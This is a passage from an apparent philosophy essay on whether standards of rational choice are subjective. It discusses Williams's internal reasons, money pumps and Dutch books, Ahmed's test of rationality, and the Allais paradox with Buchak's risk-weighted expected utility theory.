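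People also use "prefer" to mean "choose". Wedgwood considers the idea that to prefer A to B is to treat A and not B as eligible, if one treats either as eligible. But which options are eligible can depend on what else is available. Suppose a rational person is choosing between a career in the army and a career in the church, where neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The person may treat both as eligible. If a second army post becomes available, identical except that it pays $500 more, the better-paid post and the church are both eligible, but the original army post is not. So this person prefers the church to the original post when there are three options, but not when there are two. A utility function can't represent this, because the number it assigns to an option doesn't depend on the alternatives.

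The theorist could try to treat "the army when a better-paid post was available" as a separate option. But the theorems that derive utilities from preferences require the same outcome to appear in many different gambles, which is impossible if every outcome belongs to only one choice.

Finally, decision theorists sometimes treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better. But beliefs come in degrees, and thinking that A is probably better is not enough to make A the rational choice. Suppose you have a credence of 0.55 that A is better by one unit of goodness and 0.45 that B is better by a hundred. The expected advantage of B is 45 − 0.55 = 44.45 units, so you should choose B even though you think A is probably better. We can avoid this problem by saying that you prefer whichever option has the higher expected goodness. These preferences will satisfy the coherence axioms as long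 as your credences are coherent. But your beliefs about goodness then guide your choice, and Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility are redundant.

Much of this is not an objection to radical subjectivism. Wedgwood shows that likings and choices may violate the axioms without being irrational, which counts against the view that rational preferences must satisfy them, but radical subjectivists don't hold that view. They can say that a person with mixed feelings about the book should resolve them by whatever standard that person has, and they need not accept that everyone should maximise an expectation.

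Radical subjectivists can also challenge Wedgwood's positive view. For any ordinary kind of good, it seems rational to take 100 units for sure over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble is worth slightly more on average. So the goodness that rational people maximise cannot be an ordinary kind. Wedgwood calls it "choiceworthiness" and describes it as tailor-made for a theory of rational choice. A subjectivist can reply that we must know how much caution is rational before we can know how choiceworthy the gamble is. In that case, we cannot use choiceworthiness to determine whether a cautious person or a bold one has the right standard.

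The suggestion that judgements of value guide choice is the part of the argument that does trouble subjectivists of every kind. If I choose a career because I believe it is worthwhile, I seem open to correction in a way I am not if I merely like it. A subjectivist must say either that such beliefs are about what the believer cares for, or that the choice can be rational even if they are false. The second answer is easier to defend, since people can choose rationally on the basis of many other false beliefs. But it gives up the claim that ends can be assessed *only* by reference to attitudes, because an end could then be rational and still be mistaken.

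### Disagreement about standards

People who reject a standard of choice often understand it well. Many of Herweg and colleagues' subjects violated the axioms and stood by their choices when given a chance to revise them, and decision theorists have argued for decades about risk and Newcomb's problem. According to the premise about disagreement, there is also no argument that could settle such disputes without begging the question.

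In an online exchange about norms of rationality, DiGiovanni argues that we cannot settle such disputes by finding out which standard works best, because the dispute is over what it means to perform better under uncertainty. Two investors might compare their results after ten years. One made an average of $500 a year but lost $3,000 in the worst year, and the other made $200 every year. An investor who cares about averages will think the first did better, while one who cares about the worst case will think the second did. More data of the same kind would not help them agree. Similarly, when told that incoherent people will lose money, a dissenter may ask why the possibility of that loss should count against a preference.

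Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives another reason to doubt that the orthodox standard applies to everyone. Decision theorists often defend it as a theory of how to achieve one's ends, whatever they are. Thoma argues that its core requirements do not follow from that aim. They can be justified instrumentally only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, so the defence fails for someone who does not mind choosing one way today and another way tomorrow.

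But Thoma's conclusion falls short of radical subjectivism. On Thoma's argument, whether people should be coherent depends on what they want, but everyone is still required to take the means to their ends. This is compatible with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* calls the "Humean" thesis, that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. A radical subjectivist would have to add that people are free to reject even instrumental rationality.

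An objectivist can grant that the disagreement is deep and still deny that it shows anything about the facts. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and geologists argued about it for half a century, though the continents were moving the whole time. Subjectivists will answer that the geologists broadly agreed about what sort of evidence would count, and eventually found it, whereas the two investors may agree about every observable fact. This difference makes it harder to see how we would *discover* the correct standard, but it doesn't follow that there isn't one.

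Some disputants may also be talking past each other. De Canson argues that the dispute over subjective Bayesianism is about which conception of rationality to adopt, not which norms are true. If the two investors mean different things by "rational", they could both be right even though neither one's outlook makes anything rational.

The most serious difficulty comes from logic. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles tries to get the Tortoise to accept a simple inference about a triangle:

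- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z. Achilles now needs D: if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, and the list has no end. Adding premises cannot help, because the Tortoise is never willing to infer a conclusion from any set of premises.

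So no argument can persuade someone who refuses to follow any rule to accept even the simplest rule of logic. If this meant that a rule applied only to those who accept it, Z would not follow for the Tortoise, and hardly anyone believes that. Even if a standard applies to everyone, we should expect every argument for it to rely on something a dissenter may reject, so this reliance is no evidence against the standard.

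Radical subjectivists could accept that logic also depends on the reasoner's outlook, but they would then have trouble offering their own argument as more than a report of what follows for them. A better answer is to distinguish the Tortoise from people who reject expected utility theory. The Tortoise never draws a conclusion, so it is doubtful that it is reasoning at all. An investor who looks only at the worst case draws conclusions all the time, plans for retirement and can explain each purchase. Perhaps logic applies to all reasoners because nobody could reason without it, while standards of choice vary because people can manage well with different ones. Subjectivists who give this answer must exempt from their view whatever all agents have to accept in order to act, and some philosophers think that this includes a lot.

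Carroll's regress also creates a problem for the subjectivist's positive view. Suppose someone's standard is to avoid the worst outcome, and they see that refusing a bet would do so. They must still move from these two thoughts to refusing. If that move were rational only because they accepted a further standard for applying the first, they would need another standard for applying that one, and so on. As in logic, the solution is that having a standard must involve being disposed to choose accordingly, and not only accepting a statement of it. This favours versions of radical subjectivism that treat a person's standard as at least partly a disposition, rather than just a principle the person professes.

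If persistent disagreement showed that there is no common fact about which acts are rational, it would also show that there is no fact about whether radical subjectivism is true, since objectivists have heard the case for it and remain unconvinced. Subjectivists do better to claim only that argument cannot compel every dissenter to agree, and to rely on the premise about authority to explain why this matters.

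### Reasons and motivation

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which is also the source of the glass of petrol example, offers the most influential support for that premise. Williams imagines that Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life and has no desire that joining would satisfy. His family insists that he has a reason to join anyway. Williams calls this an external reason, because it is supposed to hold regardless of Owen's motivations. An internal reason depends on the agent's existing motivations, which include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires.

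Williams argues that there are only internal reasons. If something is a reason for Owen to join, Owen must be able to join *for* that reason, so the reason must be able to explain his action. The truth of his family's claim could not explain it alone, since the claim is supposed to be true even if nothing moves him. He would have to come to believe it and acquire a new motivation as a result. His family must then say that he would acquire this motivation if he deliberated correctly. But deliberation has to start from something. If Owen could reach the motivation from what he already cares about, the reason was already internal, and if he could not, it is unclear what correct deliberation would be.

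Williams accepted the unwelcome consequences. In a later paper he discusses a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. We can call the man selfish or brutal, and say that it would be better if he were kinder. But if no deliberation could lead him from his existing concerns to being kinder, we cannot truthfully say that he has a reason to be.

Externalists reply that a person can have a reason that cannot move them. Whiting, in *Keep Things in Perspective*, explains the common view that reasons are facts. On this view, the fact that it is snowing can be a reason for Holly to put on winter clothes even if she has not noticed the snow or is unmoved by it. Externalists can likewise say that the wife's misery is a reason for her husband to behave better, and that his indifference to it is a defect in him. They can also accept that reasons must be able to explain actions, since the wife's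 misery would explain a better man's kindness. It does not affect her husband because he is callous.

In response, a subjectivist can distinguish what people have reason to do from what it is rational for them to do. Someone who is served petrol but believes it is a gin and tonic has a reason not to drink it, but is not irrational if they do. So perhaps the husband also has a reason to be kinder that he cannot see from his own point of view, and is still not irrational.

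How far this helps depends on what belongs to a person's perspective. Whiting considers the proposal that people have a "subjective" reason to do something if the facts would give them a reason to do it were their beliefs true. Suppose Holly believes that it is snowing, but her standard is to dress by the day of the week, and today is a day for shorts. If her belief were true, the snow would be a reason to wear a coat, whatever she thought of coats. On this proposal, we judge Holly by the weather she believes in, but the connection between snow and coats is the same for everyone. Radical subjectivists need that connection to depend on her perspective too.

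Whiting rejects that particular proposal because it is not subjective enough. Keanu is on a bus with a bomb whose timer is counting down, and the only way off is through a window. Jumping is rational, even though it will hurt. Unknown to him, the bomb has a wiring fault and will not explode. All his beliefs about the situation may be true and reasonable, yet they do not give him a reason to jump, since the fault removes the danger. The proposal therefore wrongly implies that jumping is not rational. The example supports making rationality depend more closely on how things look to the agent, but Keanu is again ignorant only of facts, in this case about the bomb, and agrees with everybody else that one should get away from an explosion.

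A view closer to radical subjectivism is that people have a subjective reason to do whatever they *believe* they have reason to do. Whiting objects that people often act rationally without having formed any belief about their reasons. Subjectivists can reply that standards are dispositions, which people can have without thinking about them. They have more difficulty with another of Whiting's conditions. If Holly's belief about the snow comes from wishful thinking, that belief doesn't make it rational for her to put on a coat. A theory that excludes such beliefs needs a standard for assessing them. Radical subjectivists must either take this standard from Holly too, in which case it may allow wishful thinking, or admit that one standard doesn't come from her.

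Williams's argument has a similar limit. What Owen has reason to do depends on where sound deliberation would lead him from his existing concerns, and Owen does not get to decide what counts as sound. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink the petrol in his glass, because he would lose interest if he knew what it was. Williams later traced this demand for soundness to the agent's own concerns as well, but he did so by assuming that every rational deliberator has an interest in being correctly informed and reasoning correctly. The argument therefore supports a moderate view, on which agents may have different ends but share a way of reasoning from them.

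The difficulty lies in the phrase "could not come to accept". Nearly anyone could come to accept nearly any standard through hypnosis or a blow to the head, so if every route to acceptance counts, the premise about authority excludes almost nothing. If only good reasoning counts, we need to know what makes reasoning good. Giving the same answer for every agent brings back a standard that applies to everyone. The subjectivist can say that good reasoning is whatever reasoning the agent regards as good, but someone who doubted that people have authority over their own standards will not grant this. The premise would then restate the view it was meant to support.

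### Can moderate subjectivists stop halfway?

Radical subjectivists may argue instead that the moderate view is unstable. They can borrow a strategy from Parfit (1984), who argues in *Reasons and Persons* against the theory that each person should do what is best for their own life as a whole. On this theory, people may favour themselves over others, but may not favour the present over the future. Parfit objects that the theory is "incompletely relative". Someone deciding what to do asks "What shall I do now?", and "I" and "now" work in the same way. If something can be a reason for me without being a reason for you, it can also be a reason for me now without being one for me later.

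Moderate subjectivism is also incompletely relative. It holds that my ends give reasons to me and not to you, but that the same rule for pursuing ends applies to both of us. A radical subjectivist can ask why that rule should not be relative as well.

Parfit also points out that a hybrid theory can be attacked from both directions. Arguments that reasons must be neutral between times may show that they must also be neutral between people, so that everyone should care equally about everyone. Similarly, an objectivist can argue against the moderate that if a rule can apply to people who reject it, so can an end, such as avoiding agony on Tuesdays, even for someone who is indifferent to it. So even if the moderate position is unstable, that doesn't show whether we should move to radical subjectivism or to objectivism.

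The comparison also raises a problem for radical subjectivists. If reasons are relative to the agent at the time of acting, then standards should be as well. Someone who resolves on Monday to sleep on every large decision, but drops the resolution by Wednesday, would then do nothing irrational by agreeing to buy a house that afternoon without sleeping on it. Subjectivists who care about stable or reflective standards need to explain why Monday's standard applies to Wednesday's choice when other people's standards do not.

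They might defend the comparison by saying that nobody can decide what to do without using some standard, and that the only standard people can use is their own. This is true, but the same holds for belief. I can only use my own beliefs and methods to work out whether it is raining, but the weather doesn't depend on them.

Even if a standard that people could not accept has no authority over them, it does not follow that the standard they do accept has any. Perhaps no standard does. Wedgwood asks what authority our preferences have over us, given that we can sometimes resist them, and one can ask the same about our standards. A cautious investor, for example, may wonder whether to remain so cautious. The subjectivist can reply that the investor must use some standard to decide, and that this standard will then be the investor's own. If so, nobody can choose without a standard of their own,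 but to conclude that the choice is therefore rational, the argument needs the further premise that a standard is correct for people because it is the one they cannot avoid using.

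## Money pumps and betting losses as tests of rationality

Sure-loss arguments are attempts to criticise people without relying on a standard those people reject. They are meant to show that anyone with certain preferences or credences will lose something they already care about, however things turn out. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with what they had at the start, but with less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept even though together they guarantee a loss.

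### The two losses

Preferences can form a circle for reasons that look sensible. Thoma imagines someone choosing between three flats with the same rent.

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |

The tenant prefers A to B because A is larger and closer to work, which outweighs B's better view. The tenant prefers B to C because B is larger and has a better view, and C to A because C has a better view and a much shorter commute.

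Suppose the tenant starts with C and will pay $1 for each swap to a preferred flat. The letting agency offers B for C, then A for B, then C for A. The tenant accepts every offer and ends up back with C, having lost $3. The agency can then repeat the same offers.

As an example of a Dutch book, suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. If they value a bet at its expected payout, they will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win, so they pay $1.20 and get back $1. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could instead buy the two tickets from them for $0.80, and they would have to pay out $1.

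### Foresight and plans

This tenant considers each swap as if it were the last. A tenant who knows all three offers in advance can do better by working backwards from the final one, a method called backward induction. Suppose the agency leaves as soon as the tenant refuses an offer. At the third offer, the tenant would have A and would pay to swap it for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave the tenant with C and $3 less, so the tenant would refuse it. The tenant pays $1 for B, which they prefer to C, and keeps it.

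However, foresight doesn't defeat every pump. Rabinowicz (2000) describes one in *Money Pump with Foresight* in which the exploiter persists after a refusal. The agency makes an offer on each of three days, and repeats it the next day if the tenant refuses. On the last day the tenant will accept whichever swap is available. Working backwards, the tenant sees that accepting the first offer leads to having C after paying $3, and refusing it leads to having A after paying $2. The tenant would pay $1 to have C instead of A, so they accept the first offer and then the other two.

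In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a simpler pump in which the tenant pays at the start. The agency asks for $1 to leave the tenant alone. If the tenant refuses, it offers to swap C for A at no charge, and if the tenant refuses that too, it offers to swap C for B. Because the tenant would accept B at the last offer, the second offer is a choice between A now and B later, and the tenant would take A. Refusing to pay therefore leads to A, so the tenant would rather pay $1 to keep C, even though they could keep it for free by refusing all three offers.

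The tenant could avoid this by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. Gustafsson objects that the tenant prefers B to C when the last offer comes, and that it is irrational to choose against one's own overall preference. The tenant might reply that they prefer keeping C *as planned* to having B. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake, and acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally prefer. Like Broome's rule for Maurice's holidays, his answer requires a judgement about what it makes sense to care about. A radical subjectivist will not apply that judgement to someone whose own standard is to keep to plans.

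Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit people who stick to their plans, but denies that rationality requires people to stick to their plans. On this view, rationality applies to each action separately and not to the whole series of actions. This is a reason to doubt that losing money over a series of choices proves someone is irrational.

### Denying the premises

A radical subjectivist can reject several premises of these arguments, but each rejection has a price.

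| Premise | Who can deny it | Price of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes every swap it prefers | Someone who keeps to plans | Sometimes choosing what they like less at the time |
| The agent looks only at the current offer, or reasons by backward induction | Someone who considers the whole series at once | Sometimes refusing a swap that would lead to something they prefer |
| The agent prices each bet by its expected payout and ignores its other bets | Someone who judges bets together, or by their worst result | Credences alone no longer fix what a bet is worth |
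| The agent cares about the loss | Someone who doesn't mind losing money | Not minding the loss of anything else the exploiter could take |
| A loss in a merely possible situation counts against the agent | Someone whose standard covers only situations they expect | Having no good choice if an exploiter does appear |

The premise about pricing bets is the easiest to deny. Someone who looks only at the worst result would pay nothing for either ticket alone, because each might lose, but would pay up to $1 for the pair, which is certain to return $1. Their incoherent credences never cost them money. So the Dutch book works only against people who already price bets roughly as expected utility theory recommends, and it can't be used to show that anyone should price bets that way.

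Foresight doesn't protect against a Dutch book, because the bookmaker can offer both tickets at once. A buyer who values the tickets separately will pay $1.20 for a pair they can see is worth $1. This resembles a framing effect, because the buyer values the same thing differently depending on whether it is offered whole or in two parts. Many people would be embarrassed to discover this inconsistency in themselves, even if they never lost money from it.

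Denying that one cares about the loss is harder. Thoma points out that the loss could be the time it takes to go back to the agency, or the embarrassment of changing one's mind again, instead of money. Gustafsson extends the pump so that someone pays over $1 million to keep what they had, provided that adding a penny to every option doesn't change their preferences. Someone could pay this much and feel no regret, but they would be very unlike anyone we know.

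Gustafsson needs the premise about possible situations because hardly anyone will ever meet such an exploiter. The defence is that people's rationality shouldn't depend on luck. A radical subjectivist can answer that a standard may suit a person's life without covering every imaginable situation, just as a good driving rule need not work on Mars. That limitation seems minor. If it is, money pumps give people a reason to prepare for exploiters in proportion to their chance of meeting one.

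### What is wrong with the loss

It is hard to say what the tenant has done wrong by ending up with C and $3 less. Because their preferences form a circle, for each flat there is something they would have preferred, so the fact that they would have preferred C with the $3 doesn't identify the mistake. They rank C with $3 less above A but below both B and C. They rank A above B but below both C and C with $3 less. They rank each of these outcomes above one alternative and below two, yet nobody thinks that simply choosing A would be a mistake.

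Thoma concludes that we have to criticise the tenant by appeal to the simpler desires behind the tenant's preferences between whole outcomes, rather than the preferences themselves. These desires include wanting space, a short commute and money. Paying $3 to end up with the same flat frustrates the desire for money and satisfies no other desire.

This explains the loss but weakens the case against circular preferences. The tenant's desires conflict, so several rankings of the flats may reflect them equally well. The tenant can keep the circular preferences and follow them except when doing so would waste money, for example by refusing the last swap. Refusing goes against the tenant's current preference, but another acceptable ranking would support it.

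Thoma thinks the best remaining argument for the orthodox requirements treats preferences as dispositions to choose. Someone who departs from their preference ranking to escape a money pump chooses one way inside the pump and another way outside it, so their dispositions are unstable. This is a drawback only for people who want stable dispositions, so Thoma's defence applies only to them.

Even the claim that it is irrational to lose something for nothing can be disputed. Thoma discusses an example of Broome's in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham cannot compare obeying God with saving Isaac, so either choice is permissible. He sets out up the mountain, reconsiders halfway, and takes Isaac home. If he had refused at the start, he would have saved Isaac and kept the boy's trust, yet each of his choices was permissible when he made it. Many decision theorists accept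 what Thoma calls "time slice rationality", the view that rational requirements apply only to a person at a single time, so they cannot criticise Abraham for the series of choices as a whole.

### A test that uses only the agent's choices

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in *Rational Choice*, explains what is wrong with the loss without appealing to underlying desires. Consider all the outcomes that a sequence of choices could lead to, and ask which of them you would be willing to take if you could choose directly. You are rational if no sequence could ever lead you, through your own choices, to an outcome outside that group. In symbols, your choices C are rational if and only if, for every sequence T,

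C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*),

where T\* is the set of outcomes available in T, C(T\*) contains those you would choose directly, and C\*(T) contains those you might reach by choosing step by step.

Suppose you always choose more wine over less when you have two options, but would choose exactly one glass if you could have none, one or two. At a party, the host offers you a glass and will offer a second if you accept. If you take the first you will take the second, so you will end up with none or two, and not the one glass you would have chosen from all three options. If you foresaw this, you would welcome an offer from the host to limit you to one.

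Ahmed wants a definition of rationality that gives irrational people a reason to change that they can appreciate. We can show the wine drinker that their choices frustrate their own ends without taking a view on how much people should drink. Ahmed therefore claims that anyone who fails the test could be talked out of their preferences, while people who pass can dismiss our objections because they always get something that satisfies them. The idea comes from Gilboa, who waits to see whether people are embarrassed. Ahmed instead predicts from their choices that they will have something to regret.

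The test permits circular preferences. Suppose that, of the four possible results of Rabinowicz's pump, the tenant would be content with any except having C and being $3 poorer. The tenant can rule that result out by refusing the first offer, since only two swaps then remain, and can trade freely afterward. Backward induction led to accepting that offer because it involved comparing only the two results that later choices would lead to. Ahmed argues that we cannot persuade the tenant to reason that way instead of considering all the possible results.

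Most strange ends also pass these tests. Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, seems easy to exploit if he starts caring when Tuesday comes. Suppose he expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he agrees to add 2 units on Tuesday to remove 1 on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning, when he cares equally about both days, he does not mind moving 1.5 units from Tuesday to Wednesday, so he now faces 5.5 units on each day instead of 5. Ahmed points out that this loss comes from combining Monday's preferences with Tuesday's. If he stayed indifferent throughout Tuesday, as Indy does, nobody could exploit him this way.

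Ahmed's test is stricter about uncertainty, where it requires something close to Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose a woman planning for tomorrow wants a picnic in dry weather if rain would mean going to the cinema, but a museum visit in dry weather if rain would mean reading at home. Once she knows that it is dry, she must choose between the picnic and the museum, and either choice would go against one of these plans.

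This reasoning assumes that her choice on a dry day cannot depend on what she would have done in the rain. Ahmed builds this assumption into the definition, which makes a choice depend only on the options that remain. Someone whose standard takes account of what might have happened could choose the picnic in one case and the museum in the other, and carry out both plans. So the test is less neutral between standards than it first appears.

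It also applies a single condition to everyone, which seems to contradict radical subjectivism. But Ahmed's reason for the condition is that it can move the people who violate it. Suppose we tell the agent whose standard is to follow the first impulse that she will drink two glasses of wine when she would have chosen one. She may reply that one glass was her impulse on arrival and two was her impulse later, and that she doesn't want the earlier one to govern the later. Ahmed says that people cannot be indifferent to this sort of argument, but this agent is, because she does not treat her earlier choice as an end.

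If we call her irrational anyway, we are applying a standard that she rejects, and the test loses its main attraction. If we don't, the test reflects a standard that most people share and she does not. Radical subjectivists can accept the test in that form and use it to identify when someone's choices conflict with that person's own standards. An objectivist can instead reject Ahmed's undefended assumption that a criticism must be able to persuade the person it applies to.

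### Success as a foundation

In both money pump and Dutch book arguments, failure by a person's own goals counts as evidence of irrationality. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, criticises "pragmatic foundationalism", the more general doctrine that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it brings success.

Luck is an obvious problem for the doctrine, since someone who pays $1 for a 10% chance of $100 may win nothing without having chosen badly. Verbeek therefore concentrates on cases without uncertainty. The philosopher David Velleman has raised a different objection to the doctrine in these cases. If we choose a procedure because it will be successful, we are already using another procedure to make that choice, one whose rationality is part of what we are trying to establish.

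Verbeek hesitates to accept this objection, because a pragmatist can reply that we should adopt whatever procedure works and need not show that it is correct. Verbeek finds a comparison with belief more persuasive. Just as a careful investigator can reach a false conclusion and a careless one can guess the truth, a rational way of planning can fail and an irrational one can succeed. Rationality requires only a justified belief that one's procedure will succeed. This weaker requirement still counts against a tenant who can foresee the loss, as long as we know what success would be for that tenant.

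Often we do not know this from the person's preferences alone. In one of Verbeek's examples, a person has no idea which of three events will occur. They want to minimise their largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what they get and the most they could have got.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret with all three available | Largest regret with only X and Z |
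|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | Not available |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

With all three available, this person chooses X. But suppose they must first decide whether to take Y, and choose between X and Z only if they turn it down. At that point Z has the smaller regret, although it was the worst of the three at the start. Verbeek argues that this person should stick to X, because someone who cares about regret should still take account of the gamble they gave up.

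A potential drug addict can have preferences with the same pattern. At the start, they would most like to try the drug once and stop, but they know that after trying it they will prefer to continue. Verbeek says they should avoid the drug altogether rather than rely on a plan to stop.

In Verbeek's third case, which comes from David Gauthier, a boy called Mark finds girls "totally yucky" but expects to change his mind in a year or so. He could prevent this by enrolling in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate. Verbeek thinks Mark should let his preferences change, rather than enrol or hold himself to his present opinion of girls.

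The three people have the same pattern of preferences but should plan in different ways. Verbeek concludes that success is only one of many considerations that can support a way of choosing, and that these considerations must support one another because none is a foundation for the rest. Radical subjectivists can welcome the first case, in which the person's own concern with regret determines how that person should choose. Mark's case suits their view less well, because Verbeek appeals to the value of love and of growing up, which Mark does not yet appreciate. If Mark's standard is to act on his present preferences, and he knows he could not otherwise resist the change, a radical subjectivist who treats that standard as final must say that enrolling is rational for him.

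## Disputes over risk and Newcomb's problem

Verbeek's planners want different things, so different plans suit them. The disputes over risk and Newcomb's problem are a better test of whether we can use a neutral standard to choose between decision rules, because the people in them all want more money and accept the same probabilities. Both disputes have lasted more than fifty years.

### The Allais choices

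In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices. The first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could be certain of a fortune, but if they will probably get nothing anyway, they would rather try for the larger prize.

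These choices cannot both maximise expected utility. Let nothing have a utility of 0. Someone who prefers the sure million must have

u($1M) > 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.1 × u($5M), and so 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.1 × u($5M).

Someone who prefers the 10% chance of $5 million in the second choice must have the reverse, 0.1 × u($5M) > 0.11 × u($1M).

Savage himself made the usual choices when he first saw the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he explains what changed his mind. His explanation starts with a lottery in which the prizes depend on which of a hundred numbered tickets someone draws.

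| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $1M | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble | Nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | Nothing |
| 10% chance of $5M | Nothing | $5M | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical. Savage concluded that he had made an error and switched to the 11% chance of $1 million.

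People who stand by the usual choices can reply that the covered column matters. In the first choice, it means that only ticket 1 can keep them from a certain million. In the second, they will probably get nothing, no matter what ticket 1 pays. Savage's argument works only if the prize on one ticket doesn't affect how much the prize on another should count. This is the sure-thing principle, which they reject.

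### Buchak's theory of risk

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak defends the usual choices with a theory that separates two reasons for caution. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk getting nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. An expected utility theorist has to explain Bob's preference the same way as Alice's, by supposing that the second $50 adds less utility for him than the first.

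This explanation fails for larger sums. The economist Matthew Rabin considered people who, however rich they are, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If they maximise expected utility and their utility grows more slowly as they get richer, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, though hardly anybody is that cautious.

Buchak therefore adds a risk function, r, to the agent's utilities and credences. It determines how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. To value a gamble, begin with the utility of its worst outcome. Then, for each step up to the next best outcome, multiply the gain in utility by r of the probability of doing at least that well, and add the result. For outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the risk-weighted expected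 utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(x₂ or better)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = 0 for every probability below 1, the agent considers only the worst result. The function r(p) = p² lies between these and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. If Bob has this function and values money in proportion to its amount, the coin flip is worth $25 to him.

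In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak recalls an example that yields the usual Allais choices. The example sets r(p) = p² and assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million. In the first choice, the gamble offers a 99% chance of at least one unit of utility and a 10% chance of a second, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, less than the sure million, which is worth 1.

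| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sure $1M | 1 | **1** |
| Gamble | **1.09** | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1M | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5M | **0.2** | **0.02** |

For this agent, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0199 of weight, more than nine times the 0.0021 added by going from 10% to 11%.

Buchak argues that the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire. Two people can agree about how likely each outcome is and how good it would be, and still disagree about whether to secure a decent outcome or try for an excellent one. Expected utility theorists give everyone the same answer. Buchak thinks rationality doesn't require a single answer, just as it doesn't require everyone to have the same utilities.

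Buchak still requires everyone's preferences to satisfy a set of axioms, though a weaker set than the orthodox one. Preferences must be transitive, for instance, and a higher chance of a better prize can never make a gamble worse. The theory thus leaves more to the agent than moderate subjectivism does, but far less than radical subjectivism does.

### Is a million dollars ever certain?

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object to Buchak's use of the Allais choices. People want money for what it brings, and what it brings is uncertain. Someone who buys a house with a million dollars may make a lifelong friend next door or find lead in the soil, so the "sure" million is itself a gamble. This makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, who can replace the million with its average value. It does matter in Buchak's theory, which gives special weight to certainty, because even the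 "sure" million has no certain outcome.

Thoma and Weisberg recalculated the example, representing each sum of money as a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ yields the usual choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, some do, but the agent must then have a credence of 0.9999999999999 that life would go better with the million than without it.

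Buchak has two replies. The first is that these curves have the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely but doesn't rule them out, so the curve for life with the million should have a long tail on the low side. Life without the money will probably be ordinary but could turn out very well, so its curve should have a long tail on the high side. Five million is also probably worth much less than twice what one million is worth. If it is worth 1.3 times as much, r(p) = p² can yield the usual choices while leaving a 0.3% chance that life with the million falls below a utility of 0.5.

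Buchak's other reply is that people are meant to take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value. When they explain their choices, they treat the million as certain. If that is a mistake about money, they have misapplied a sensible way of reasoning, and the theory still describes that reasoning correctly. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with both replies.

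The second reply seems right about the general question, although it weakens the Allais choices as evidence. We can ask, without mentioning money, whether it is rational to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Buchak compares a dull, stable job, with a utility of 4, to a risky start-up with four possible results, whose descriptions are meant to include everything the person cares about. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01, but it is worth only 3.10 to someone with r(p) = p². Thoma and Weisberg's objection does not show that this person is wrong to take the stable job.

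We can also make the usual choices fit expected utility theory by treating "getting nothing after turning down a sure million" as a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. But as with Maurice's holidays, if every such distinction is legitimate, the theory forbids very little. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak answers a more developed argument by Richard Pettigrew that expected utility theory can capture these preferences.

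### What people say about their choices

The philosopher James Joyce suspects that the usual choices come from two irrational habits. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and the description of a choice affects what they count as a loss. People offered a sure million may feel that they already own it.

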